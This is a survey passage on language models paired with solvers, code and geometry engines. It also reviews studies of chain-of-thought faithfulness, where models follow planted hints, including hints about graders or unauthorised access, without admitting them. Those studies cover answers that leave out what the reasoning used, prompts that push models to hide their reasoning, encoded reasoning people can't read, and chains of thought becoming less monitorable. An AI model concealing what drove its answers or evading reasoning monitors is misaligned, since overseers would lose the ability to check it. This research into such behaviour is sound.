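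Wang and colleagues tested four strong models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), allowing one attempt with each method. On ProofWriter problems of depth 5, the models scored between 96.4% and 98.6% with written steps and about 98.6% or 98.7% with a solver. On PrOntoQA, both methods scored 100%. On ordering puzzles, the solver systems did slightly worse. The large advantage of solvers had disappeared for proofs of up to five steps.

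The researchers then generated longer problems that also use "not" and "or", so they go beyond Horn rules. The table shows accuracy by the minimum number of inferences a problem needs, which is not the same as the number of rounds.

| Inferences needed | Written steps | Solver | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 0.7 |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 0.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 5.3 |
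| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 8.3 |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 14.4 |

The solver itself makes no more mistakes on a proof of 17 steps than on one of 2. Accuracy in the solver's row of the table falls because the model has more to translate and more names to keep consistent in longer problems. The results for 14 to 17 inferences show what kind of mistake was common.

| Correct answer | Written steps | Solver |
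|---|---|---|
| True | 42.7% | 58.3% |
| False | 29.4% | 56.5% |
| Undetermined | 94.1% | 98.3% |

With both methods, nearly all the errors were on problems that had a definite answer. A missing link in the translation would have this effect, because it can destroy a proof but rarely creates one. Translations that failed to run can't explain many of these errors. Wang and colleagues replaced each failed run with a random choice among the three answers, which would be wrong about two thirds of the time on undetermined problems, but the solver systems got 98.3% of the undetermined problems right.

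The researchers used four language models to classify 169 wrong answers that GPT-5 gave when reasoning in written steps. The models attributed 76% of the errors to faulty reasoning, such as invalid inferences or misread premises, and 18% to invented facts. Invented facts accounted for about half of the errors on the shortest problems but only 5% on the longest.

Wang and colleagues regard the solver's advantage as an upper bound, because a program generated the problems from logical formulas, and such sentences may be easy to turn back into logic. However, their data cleaning may have favoured written steps, because they discarded every problem on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which would remove some of the problems that models find hard. The point at which solvers begin to help depends on the model. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate without a solver on PROLONG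 problems of depth 16, which involve hundreds of rules.

Using a solver can make a model much less accurate if it translates problems poorly. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% on ProofWriter with written steps but only 45.0% with a solver. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 did not translate the problems as instructed and tried to solve them in English, so the solver had almost nothing it could run. By contrast, a solver raised the ProofWriter score of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights by 4.8 points.

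### Letting the model write and run code

A model that can run code doesn't need a ready-made solver. It can write the inference procedure along with the facts and rules:

```
known = {"student", "paid"}
rules = [({"student", "paid"}, "member"),
         ({"student"}, "card"),
         ({"member"}, "insured"),
         ({"insured", "card"}, "borrow")]

while True:
    new = {c for premises, c in rules if premises <= known} - known
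    if not new:
        break
    known |= new

print("borrow" in known)
```

This program forward chains in rounds, as in the opening section, and prints `True`. Writing the procedure gives the model more freedom but also more ways to go wrong. For example, if the model left out the loop, the program would apply each rule only once, to the original facts, and miss the proof. The model can also test its program, read the error messages and revise the code.

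*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measures how much running code helps on a related task, rebuilding a hidden Boolean circuit from examples. The circuit combines many terms by *exclusive or*, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Each term has a switch and checks whether three particular bits out of twelve are all 1. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 rows of inputs and outputs, and must find the next term.

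For example, in a smaller version with four bits and two bits per term, the known term checks bits 1 and 2, and the new term is on in every row.

| Row | Known term's switch | Bits 1–4 | Output | Known term contributes | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 1 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | off | 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | on | 1 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the known term's contribution from the output leaves the new term's contribution, which is 1 in rows 1 and 2. Only bits 2 and 3 are 1 in both rows, so the new term checks those bits. With 127 known terms, about half of them on in any row, the model has to work out around 2,000 contributions across the 32 rows. A single mistake in a row reverses that row's result.

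Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with and without a tool for running code. Guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts.

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

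(Four more of Sol's attempts with code at 255 terms ended in server errors. Counting them as failures lowers its score to 88%.)

Writing code might help a model for reasons other than running it, since a program could clarify the method and several rounds with the tool give the model more chances to correct itself. To separate these effects from that of running the code, Koplow and colleagues let two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion weights, solve a step with 31 known terms by running code. They then kept the successful program and its output in the conversation, turned off execution, and asked for the next term with new examples. Each model could revise its answer three times. The smaller one got 0.2% right at first and 0% after revising, and the larger stayed at 0.4%, about the same as guessing.

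So even with the correct method in front of them, these models needed something else to carry it out. Koplow and colleagues didn't repeat this control with Sol or Opus, which might follow a written program more reliably. But the conclusion fits the results for both, since each could often solve the task with 15 known terms but almost never with 127.

The task differs from rule chaining in two ways. The model has to discover a term from examples, whereas the text of a Horn problem states every rule. The known terms also don't depend on one another, so a program can work them out in any order, while forward chaining can't use a conclusion before deriving it. Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms "depth", but it is closer to an amount of work than to a proof depth. The experiment shows that code can take over a long exact calculation, and a large deduction is mostly that kind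 of calculation once the rules are in a formal language.

Each trial also supplied all the earlier terms and asked only for the next one. Rebuilding a whole circuit would require every step to be right, so even rare errors could add up. However, a program that works for one step should work for the others too.

### How much of the problem this removes

If the facts and rules are already in a formal language, handing them to a solver removes the problem almost entirely. A Prolog interpreter easily solves the PROLONG programs that most models failed to solve. The model only has to pass the program on unchanged.

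When the input is ordinary text, errors arise in translating it into premises rather than in the inference. Translation errors add up with each sentence, but usually more slowly than reasoning errors add up with each step. For example, a model translates "Every student has a campus card" once, and the solver can then apply it to a thousand students without risking another error, while a model that writes out its own steps could make a mistake with each student.

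Separating translation from inference also makes the result easier to check. A second program can verify the proof, and a person only has to compare each formal statement with the sentence it came from. But that person still has to notice when "only" has become "all", or when the solver's input omits the fact that undergraduates are students. Voting among several translations helps if the mistakes vary, but not if the model mistranslates the sentence the same way every time.

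Comparing a solver's answer with one from a chain of thought may catch more of these errors. *LINC* reports that the two methods make very different kinds of mistakes, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right when the same model writes both the chain of thought and the translation, because it may misread "only" in both.

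## Forward-chaining engines with learned parts

A solver can derive statements only about the objects in its input, but many geometry proofs need a point that the problem never mentions, and there are infinitely many points to choose from. AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model only to suggest such points and a forward-chaining engine to do the inference. Other systems keep the chaining procedure fixed and learn the rules.

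### The missing point in an isosceles triangle

Suppose that a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the engine has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. It has no ready-made theorem about isosceles triangles, but it knows that two different triangles with the same three side lengths have the same angles. The diagram contains only one triangle, so the engine has nothing to compare it with and stops. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, makes the proof routine:

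1. AB = AC, as the problem states.
2. BD = DC, because D is the midpoint of BC.
3. AD is a side of both ABD and ACD, so these triangles have the same three side lengths.
4. The angles ABD and ACD are therefore equal.
5. D lies on BC, so these are the angles of the original triangle at B and C.

AlphaGeometry's engine alternates between applying Horn rules about points, lines and circles and doing algebra. For example, if *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the directions of four lines, and *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, then *a* + *c* equals both 2*b* and 2*d*, so *b* = *d*. The engine finds all such equalities by solving the equations together. Each new equality may allow another Horn rule to apply, so the engine repeats both steps until neither adds anything. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

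### Training examples from random diagrams

Few geometry proofs are machine-readable, so Trinh and colleagues used the engine to generate new ones. A generator draws a random diagram by adding one object at a time, which keeps the premises consistent. The engine then computes the closure and records which earlier statements each conclusion came from. For every conclusion, a *traceback* follows these records back to the premises that the proof needs.

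Suppose the generator draws the isosceles triangle with D as the midpoint of BC, and also adds E, the midpoint of AB. Two of the conclusions could become these training examples:

| Conclusion | Premises found by traceback | Problem given to the model | Point added in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD is perpendicular to BC | AB = AC; D is the midpoint of BC | The triangle and D | None |
| The angles at B and C are equal | AB = AC; D is the midpoint of BC | The triangle only | D |

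Neither proof uses E, so the program drops E from both examples. The first conclusion mentions D, so D stays in the problem. The second conclusion mentions only A, B and C, which can be drawn without D, so the program moves D from the premises to the proof. This gives the model an example of a useful point to add.

Traceback can keep points that the proof doesn't need. AlphaGeometry removes them by trying to delete every possible subset of the added points, rerunning the engine each time, which would take about a thousand runs for ten points. Its successor tries deleting the points one by one, so ten points would need only ten runs.

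Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises and obtained 100 million different theorems with proofs. Of these proofs, 9 million add at least one point. None of the theorems in their olympiad test was among the 100 million. They trained a transformer with 151 million weights on all the proofs, then trained it further on those that add points.

### The search and its results

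AlphaGeometry runs the engine first on a new problem. If the engine can't reach the goal, the model proposes a new point, and the engine derives everything it can from the enlarged diagram. The program keeps up to 512 alternative sets of added points and repeats the process up to 16 times. A useless point wastes time, but it can't make a false statement provable as long as the engine's rules are sound, because adding a point doesn't change the rest of the diagram.

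The test consists of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for secondary-school students. Trinh and colleagues translated the problems into the engine's language by hand. On average, human gold medallists would solve about 25.9 of them.

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Horn rules only | 7 |
| Full engine: Horn rules and algebra | 14 |
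| Full engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the first stage of training | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

With the trained model, the engine thus solved 11 more problems than it could alone. Trinh and colleagues conclude from the next-to-last row that learning to predict the engine's deductions helps the model choose points. That is plausible, because a point is useful only if this engine can use it. But the version without the first stage also trained for about a tenth as long, which may explain part of the difference.

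A later experiment makes the language model look less important. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, built an engine about 20 times faster. Without a neural network, they solved 25 of the same problems by adding random points, and 28 by preferring points with an unexpected property in the numerical drawing, such as a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. They also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong.

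Their engine can also handle two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's can't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how points are chosen. It does show that a fast engine with many attempts can match a learned model on this test. However, the test is small, and Duan and colleagues point out that it contains mostly easier olympiad problems.

### AlphaGeometry2 and the systems of 2026

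*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended both parts of the system. The new engine also allows one point to have two names. Suppose the goal is to prove that X, where lines *a* and *b* meet, lies on a circle. The model can add a point X′ where *a* meets the circle. If the engine then proves that X′ also lies on *b*, X′ is on both lines and is therefore the same point as X, so X lies on the circle.

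The model also receives more information before it proposes a point: what the engine has derived so far, what else the engine could derive if the goal were true, and what else appears to be true in the drawing. The second of these gives some of the benefit of backward chaining. Several searches run at once and share any facts they prove about the original diagram, much as the branches in LogicTree share a list.

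AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. The engine alone solved 16, the first AlphaGeometry solved 27, and the average gold medallist would solve 40.9. Repeated attempts were essential here too. Of 26 problems that need an added point, the models solved only two when they gave their single most likely suggestion, and nine when they gave 32 varied suggestions without further search.

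The older 30-problem test no longer separates the best systems. AlphaGeometry2 solves all 30, and so does TongGeometry, the system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024). On the 50-problem test, *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a language model solved 44. The model was trained on only 13,000 examples and can call an engine more than 200 times per problem.

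In *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026), Claude solves 21 of the 30 older problems with no extra training, using fewer than 200 executable rules. The system also handles solid geometry and conic sections. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) presents a stronger engine, but it still fails on problems that its language can't express, that contain too many points or that need an added point.

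General models have learned to write olympiad proofs in ordinary language. Chervonyi and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 as solving none of the 50 geometry problems. But *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think both reached gold-medal level without a symbolic engine at the 2025 IMO, which also covers other fields of mathematics. Human judges had to check those proofs. ByteDance's system for the same competition kept a forward-chaining engine for geometry (*Seed-Prover*, 2025).

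### Learning the rules by gradient descent

AlphaGeometry learns which points to add, but people wrote its rules. *Inductive logic programming* is a set of methods for learning the rules themselves from examples. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) describes a program that lists every candidate rule that fits a template, gives the candidates adjustable weights, and runs forward chaining with all of them at once. Each statement has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being known or unknown, so a small change in a weight produces a small change in the conclusions, as gradient descent requires.

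Suppose A is a fact, B isn't, and the training data say that C is true. The program has to choose between the rules A→C and B→C, whose weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ both start at 0. It turns the weights into shares that add up to 1:

*p*₁ = e<sup>*w*₁</sup> / (e<sup>*w*₁</sup> + e<sup>*w*₂</sup>), *p*₂ = 1 − *p*₁.

Both shares start at 0.5. A has the value 1 and B has the value 0, so one round of inference gives C the value

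*c* = *p*₁ × 1 + *p*₂ × 0 = 0.5.

The correct value is 1. The program measures the error as −ln *c*, which is 0.69. The slope of this error is −0.5 for *w*₁ and +0.5 for *w*₂. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, here with a step size of 1.

| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Share of A→C | Share of B→C | Value of C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
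| After | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Further updates push the share of A→C towards 1, and the program can then print it as an ordinary rule.

In the full method, a rule with two premises multiplies their values, so premises at 0.9 and 0.8 support a conclusion at 0.72. The program runs a fixed number of rounds and combines an old value *x* with a new one *y* as *x* + *y* − *xy*, which never exceeds 1. The gradient passes back through all the rounds, so an error in a late conclusion can lead to a correction in a rule the program used much earlier.

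The learned rules can apply to much larger problems than the training examples. In one experiment, Evans and Grefenstette gave the program the numbers 0 to 6 and labelled those divisible by 3. The program invented the relation "three greater". It learned that 0 belongs to the group and that any number three greater than a member also belongs. These rules are correct for every whole number. The method also performed reasonably well when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

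However, chaining with a learned rule is only as reliable as the rule. If A and B had both been facts in the two-rule example, C would have had the value 1 whatever the weights, so training would not have favored either rule. If A and B always occur together in training, the program may learn the wrong rule, just as BERT learned to use features that happened to predict the answer.

### Why the list of candidates gets too long

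The program needs a weight for every candidate, and the candidates multiply quickly. Suppose a rule has two premises, each stating one of three relations between two of the variables X, Y and Z. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible premises and 378 ways to choose two of them, allowing repeats. Evans and Grefenstette let two rules together define each new relation, and give a weight to each pair of rules. If both rules come from this list, that makes 378², or about 143,000 weights for one relation. With six relations to choose from instead of three, there are about 2.2 million. (The program discards some of these candidates, such as rules that use their own conclusion as a premise.)

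The method also has to compute what each pair of rules implies for every combination of objects in every round. The researchers therefore limited relations to two objects and tested the method only on problems with small training sets. Giving weights to single rules instead of pairs saved memory but worked much less well.

A template shortens the list of possible rules by fixing how many relations the program may invent and which kinds of premise each rule may use. But whoever writes the template may build part of the solution into it. Training can also get stuck. On a harder task, recognising multiples of 5, it succeeded from only 30% of random starting weights. *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* (2019) replaces the list with a small trainable network for each relation. Each network learns which premises to include, so the possible rules don't all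 have to be written out in advance.

### A guarantee for rules that are only mostly right

Most rules about everyday life have exceptions. Robust Logic, a system the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 2000, allows for them by attaching an accuracy to each learned rule. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) proposes a way to add part of Robust Logic to language models.

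In Valiant's example, Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue took revenge on Bob. A system might learn from many such scenes that people take revenge on those who insult someone they like. Robust Logic adds a rule's conclusion to its description of the scene so that the next rule can use that conclusion. Valiant claims that this chaining is sound in a probabilistic sense. For instance, if training data show that each rule is 90% accurate, a conclusion from chaining them might be guaranteed to be at least 80% accurate.

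For two rules, that figure follows from adding up the errors. If each rule is wrong in at most 10% of scenes, at least one of them is wrong in at most 20%. More generally, for *k* rules with error rate ε, the conclusion is right in at least

1 − *k*ε

of scenes. The errors don't have to be independent. Thirty rules that are each 99% accurate give a guarantee of 70%, but ten rules at 90% give no guarantee at all.

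The bound assumes that each rule is as accurate on scenes that earlier rules have changed as it was on the training scenes. Suppose a second rule is that people who take revenge get into trouble, and it is 90% accurate when the text reports the revenge. If its accuracy falls to 70% on scenes where the first rule has inferred the revenge, the guarantee for both rules together drops from 80% to 60%. Valiant states this assumption, but whether it holds for ordinary text has to be tested.

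Valiant now proposes a way of encoding text so that a network can learn such rules efficiently. A language-analysis program attaches extra tokens to each person's name, marking that Bob insulted someone, that Joe was insulted and is liked, and that Sue likes someone. The rule about revenge then becomes a combination of four simple conditions on these tokens. Valiant proves that such a combination gives the right predictions if no relation occurs more than once in the scene.

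Repeated relations can cause wrong predictions because the tokens don't record which people each relation connects. If the text adds that Joan likes Bill, Joan is also marked as someone who likes, and the formula wrongly predicts that she will take revenge too. Valiant doesn't regard this as a serious problem, since a trained network would learn a different function, tested on real text. But his proof doesn't cover that function. He calls the scheme a heuristic, partial version of Robust Logic and says it still needs experiments. In an earlier small-scale experiment, chaining learned rules improved the prediction of missing words, but that experiment used a different encoding.

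### What geometry provides

Trinh and colleagues list four things another field would need to use AlphaGeometry's method: a formal representation of its objects, a generator of random premises, an inference engine and a traceback procedure. They expect the first two to be difficult in combinatorics, where formal representations are still at an early stage.

The rules also have to be exact, because the engine's conclusions become training data without anyone checking them. The longest generated proof has 247 steps. If each step were 99% accurate and errors were independent, only about 8% of proofs that long would be free of errors. An inexact rule like the one about revenge would add many false theorems to the training set.

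Having a complete set of rules matters less. AlphaGeometry2's engine lacks several advanced techniques, such as inversion, which can turn lines into circles. Chervonyi and colleagues attribute two of the system's eight unsolved problems to this gap, but note that more added points and longer proofs could in theory make up for it. The system couldn't attempt the other six because they involve inequalities or a variable number of points, which its language can't express.

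Another advantage of geometry is that a program can measure a drawing, which it can't do when reasoning about Bob, Joe and Sue. The engine uses measurements to check conditions such as whether three points lie on a line, and Duan and colleagues' heuristics use them to find promising points before proving anything about them.

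## Experiments on whether stated reasoning produced the answer

AlphaGeometry's engine records which earlier statements each conclusion came from, so its proof shows how it reached the conclusion. A language model keeps no such record, and its chain of thought can be a valid proof that had no effect on the answer. Even so, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent research papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

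### Correct steps and steps that matter

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It is separate from correctness. The worked example in the opening section has the facts A and B, the rules A∧B→C, A→E, C→D and D∧E→F, and the query F. A model that answers "provable" could be in any of four situations.

| | The answer depends on the written steps | The answer doesn't depend on them |
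|---|---|---|
| The steps are right | The model writes "C, E, D, F" and answers from that list | The model goes by the number of rules, but writes "C, E, D, F" anyway |
| The steps are wrong | The model writes "B gives D", which no rule allows, and uses D to get F | The model goes by the number of rules, but writes "B gives D" and then "F" anyway |

A solver can check whether the steps are correct (top row versus bottom row). It can't check whether the answer depended on them (left column versus right), because the text is the same in both cases. In PROLONG, for instance, GPT-5.5 misattributed missing facts but still reached the right verdict, and those errors don't show whether the verdict depended on the stated steps.

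A chain of thought can also mislead by leaving out something that influenced the answer, even if the model used every step it wrote. Experimenters look for such omissions by planting a cue in the prompt. They edit the written steps to find out whether the answer depends on them.

### Planting a cue in the prompt

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The experimenter asks again with one extra sentence, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C." If the model now answers C, the extra sentence probably caused the change. The experimenter then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

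Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they built sets of similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, and found that the feature affected the answers although none of the chains of thought mentioned it. This counts against the simple picture in which the question leads to the steps and only the steps lead to the answer.

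Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

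These percentages cover only the questions on which the hint worked. The following counts are invented to show the calculation.

| What happens after the hint is added | Questions out of 200 (invented) |
|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | 130 |
| The answer changes, but not to the one in the hint | 10 |
| The answer changes to the one in the hint, and the model mentions the hint | 45 |
| The answer changes to the one in the hint, and the model doesn't mention it | 15 |

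The hint changed 60 of the 200 answers, so its influence rate is 30%. The disclosure rate is 45/60, or 75%, because it excludes the 140 questions where the hint didn't change the answer.

Some of the 60 changes to the hinted answer may have been accidental. The model also switched 10 times to one of the two options that were neither its original answer nor the hinted one. If accidental changes are equally likely to go to any option, about five of the 60 were accidental. If the model didn't mention the hint in any of those five, it disclosed the hint in 45 of the 55 changes that the hint caused, or 82%.

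### Twelve models and two ways of counting

Young repeated the experiment on twelve reasoning models with publicly available weights. The experiment used 300 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. For each question, Young picked a wrong answer at random and used it in all six hints. One hint only moved that answer to the first position, and it changed too few answers to analyse. The other five changed 10,276 answers.

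Young then measured disclosure in two ways. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. The alternative method counted any chain of thought containing words such as "professor" as disclosure, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Disclosure, Claude as judge | Disclosure, word search and panel |
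|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The disclosure rate for the professor's opinion is nearly twice as high by one measure as by the other, which moves it from the second least disclosed hint to the most disclosed. Models usually mentioned the professor, but in many of these cases Claude did not judge that the reasoning relied on him. Whether such a mention counts as disclosure depends on what the reader wants to know, since a chain of thought might note his opinion, argue for the same answer on other grounds and never admit that the opinion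 decided the answer.

Disclosure rates also varied widely between models. With Claude as judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale disclosed 89.9% of the hints that had changed its answers, while ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash disclosed 39.7%. The average over all cases was 69.7%, and model size explained almost none of the variation between models. The same model's rate can differ between experiments. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

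Whether a model reports using a hint may also depend on whether the hint points to the right answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A helpful hint agrees with a valid derivation, so the derivation looks like a complete explanation even when the hint is left out, which makes omissions hardest to notice when the written proof is correct.

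### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and a final answer shown to the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Hint-related words in the chain of thought | Hint-related words in the answer | Share of cases |
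|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would miss most mentions of the hints. The gap was largest for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which used hint-related words in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, such words appeared only in the chain of thought in just 19.6% of cases. Models mentioned the hint about an earlier conversation only in the chain of thought in 72.2% of cases, the highest share for any hint. They mentioned the professor in both the chain of thought and the answer in 58.8% of cases.

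A word search is an imprecise way to detect whether a model discloses a hint. The list for the earlier-conversation hint includes "consistent", the list for the grader hint includes "evaluation", and both words can appear in reasoning that ignores the hint. A chain of thought is usually much longer than an answer, so it has more chances of an accidental match. Short answers also omit most of the legitimate reasoning. Young suggests that the gap is a by-product of training rather than deliberate deception, which the data can't settle. Either way, users who see only the answer don't see what the reasoning discloses.

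### What silence about a hint shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these experiments equate leaving out a hint with unfaithfulness. Doing so assumes that a network's computation could be written out in full as a series of steps, which may not be possible. A chain of thought can also leave out the hint while the answer still depends on every step in it. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is C might lead a model to look for arguments for C and write down three, which then produce the answer, without the model ever mentioning the professor.

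The most detailed experiment is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a report. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" in a single forward pass, without a scratchpad. If a hint takes several steps to decipher, writing them down can help the model.

To test this, METR collected mathematics questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts and that have whole-number answers, so that guessing was impractical. It then added 131 different clues. One was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a 54-character Latin phrase, or 4,056. METR also measured the probability each model gave to the clue's answer without writing anything. If this was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

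METR then distinguished two standards. *Strict faithfulness* requires the model to acknowledge the clue. *Relaxed faithfulness* also accepts a response that shows every major step of the model's reasoning from the clue to the answer. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that claims to have dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then adds 7, passes only the relaxed standard, because it gives a false source but shows the calculation. A model that attributes the number 23 to divine inspiration fails both.

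METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. In 21,272 attempts with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three that plausibly failed a relaxed standard of faithfulness. The models did not reliably meet the strict standard, even with complex clues.

The chain of thought also revealed clue use that the model didn't acknowledge. OpenAI's o3, which saw the question and the model's output but not the clue, flagged 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and correctly left 96.2% of the others unflagged. Where clue use is rare, this would still produce many false alarms. If one attempt in 100 used a clue, only about 21% of the flagged attempts would have used one.

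METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to follow the clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may also have made the models more likely to mention the clues. METR tried to counter this with prompts designed to make the models hide their reasoning, and the results still held when the pressure to hide it was modest.

The argument also applies to deduction, where the written steps are likely to matter whenever a proof is too deep for the network's layers. But people may not be able to read those steps. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models encoded reasoning in text that people couldn't interpret. Readability may also change between generations of models. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable.

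### Editing the steps

Lanham and colleagues tested the dependence on written steps directly in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They changed the chains of thought of Claude models and looked at whether the answers changed. In the worked example, the edits would look like this:

- Truncation: keep only "C, E" and ask for the answer. If the model still answers "provable", it may not need the rest.
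- Corruption: replace "C gives D" with "C gives G". A model that relies on this line may no longer derive F.
- Paraphrase: reword the steps without changing their content. If the answer changes, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

According to Young, the effect of the written steps on the answers varied substantially between tasks. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that difficulty explains some of this variation in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They took correct answers with at least three written steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. A model that continues from the error has less opportunity to start again from the question than one asked for the answer in a new turn.

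The table shows how often the corrupted step led to a wrong answer, with the model's original accuracy on the task in brackets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains more difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
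| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion weights | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more often on tasks that were harder for the model. Because the corruptions differed between datasets, Jia and Mu also compared tasks with the same kind of corruption. Changing a number in Gemma's reasoning led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Inserting a false statement in words did so in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases. Among MMLU subjects, which all use the same format and corruptions, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

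Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains, and the kind of corruption for 0.8%. These figures depend on the mix of tasks in the data, and the kind of corruption can still have a large effect. On the hard arithmetic problems alone, the error rate was 46 points higher after changing a number than after inserting a false statement.

Scoring errors also explain part of the difference between datasets. Two people who checked a random sample attributed 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations to the corrupted step, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The human figures were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the datasets stayed the same.

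### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

Jia and Mu call reasoning "decorative" when the model recovers the right answer despite the corruption. But a model can recover either by ignoring the written steps or by checking them. When a language model classified the recoveries as silent bypassing or explicit self-correction, the share it labeled as bypassing ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions it was given. Only the distinction between recovering and going wrong was stable. A network's activations may help distinguish bypassing from self-correction.

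This ambiguity is serious for rule problems because the rules remain in the prompt, so a model that reads "C gives G" can compare it with C→D, reject it and continue correctly. A careful reasoner should do this, but it would get the same score on this test as a model whose answer was fixed as "provable" before it wrote anything. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's low error rates may reflect such checking, since its training on reasoning encourages self-correction. Jia and Mu favour this explanation.

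A changed answer is easier to interpret than an unchanged one, because it shows that the edited text affected the output. But the model didn't write the edited step, so the experiment shows only that the answer can depend on the chain of thought. It doesn't show that the original steps describe the computation that produced them.

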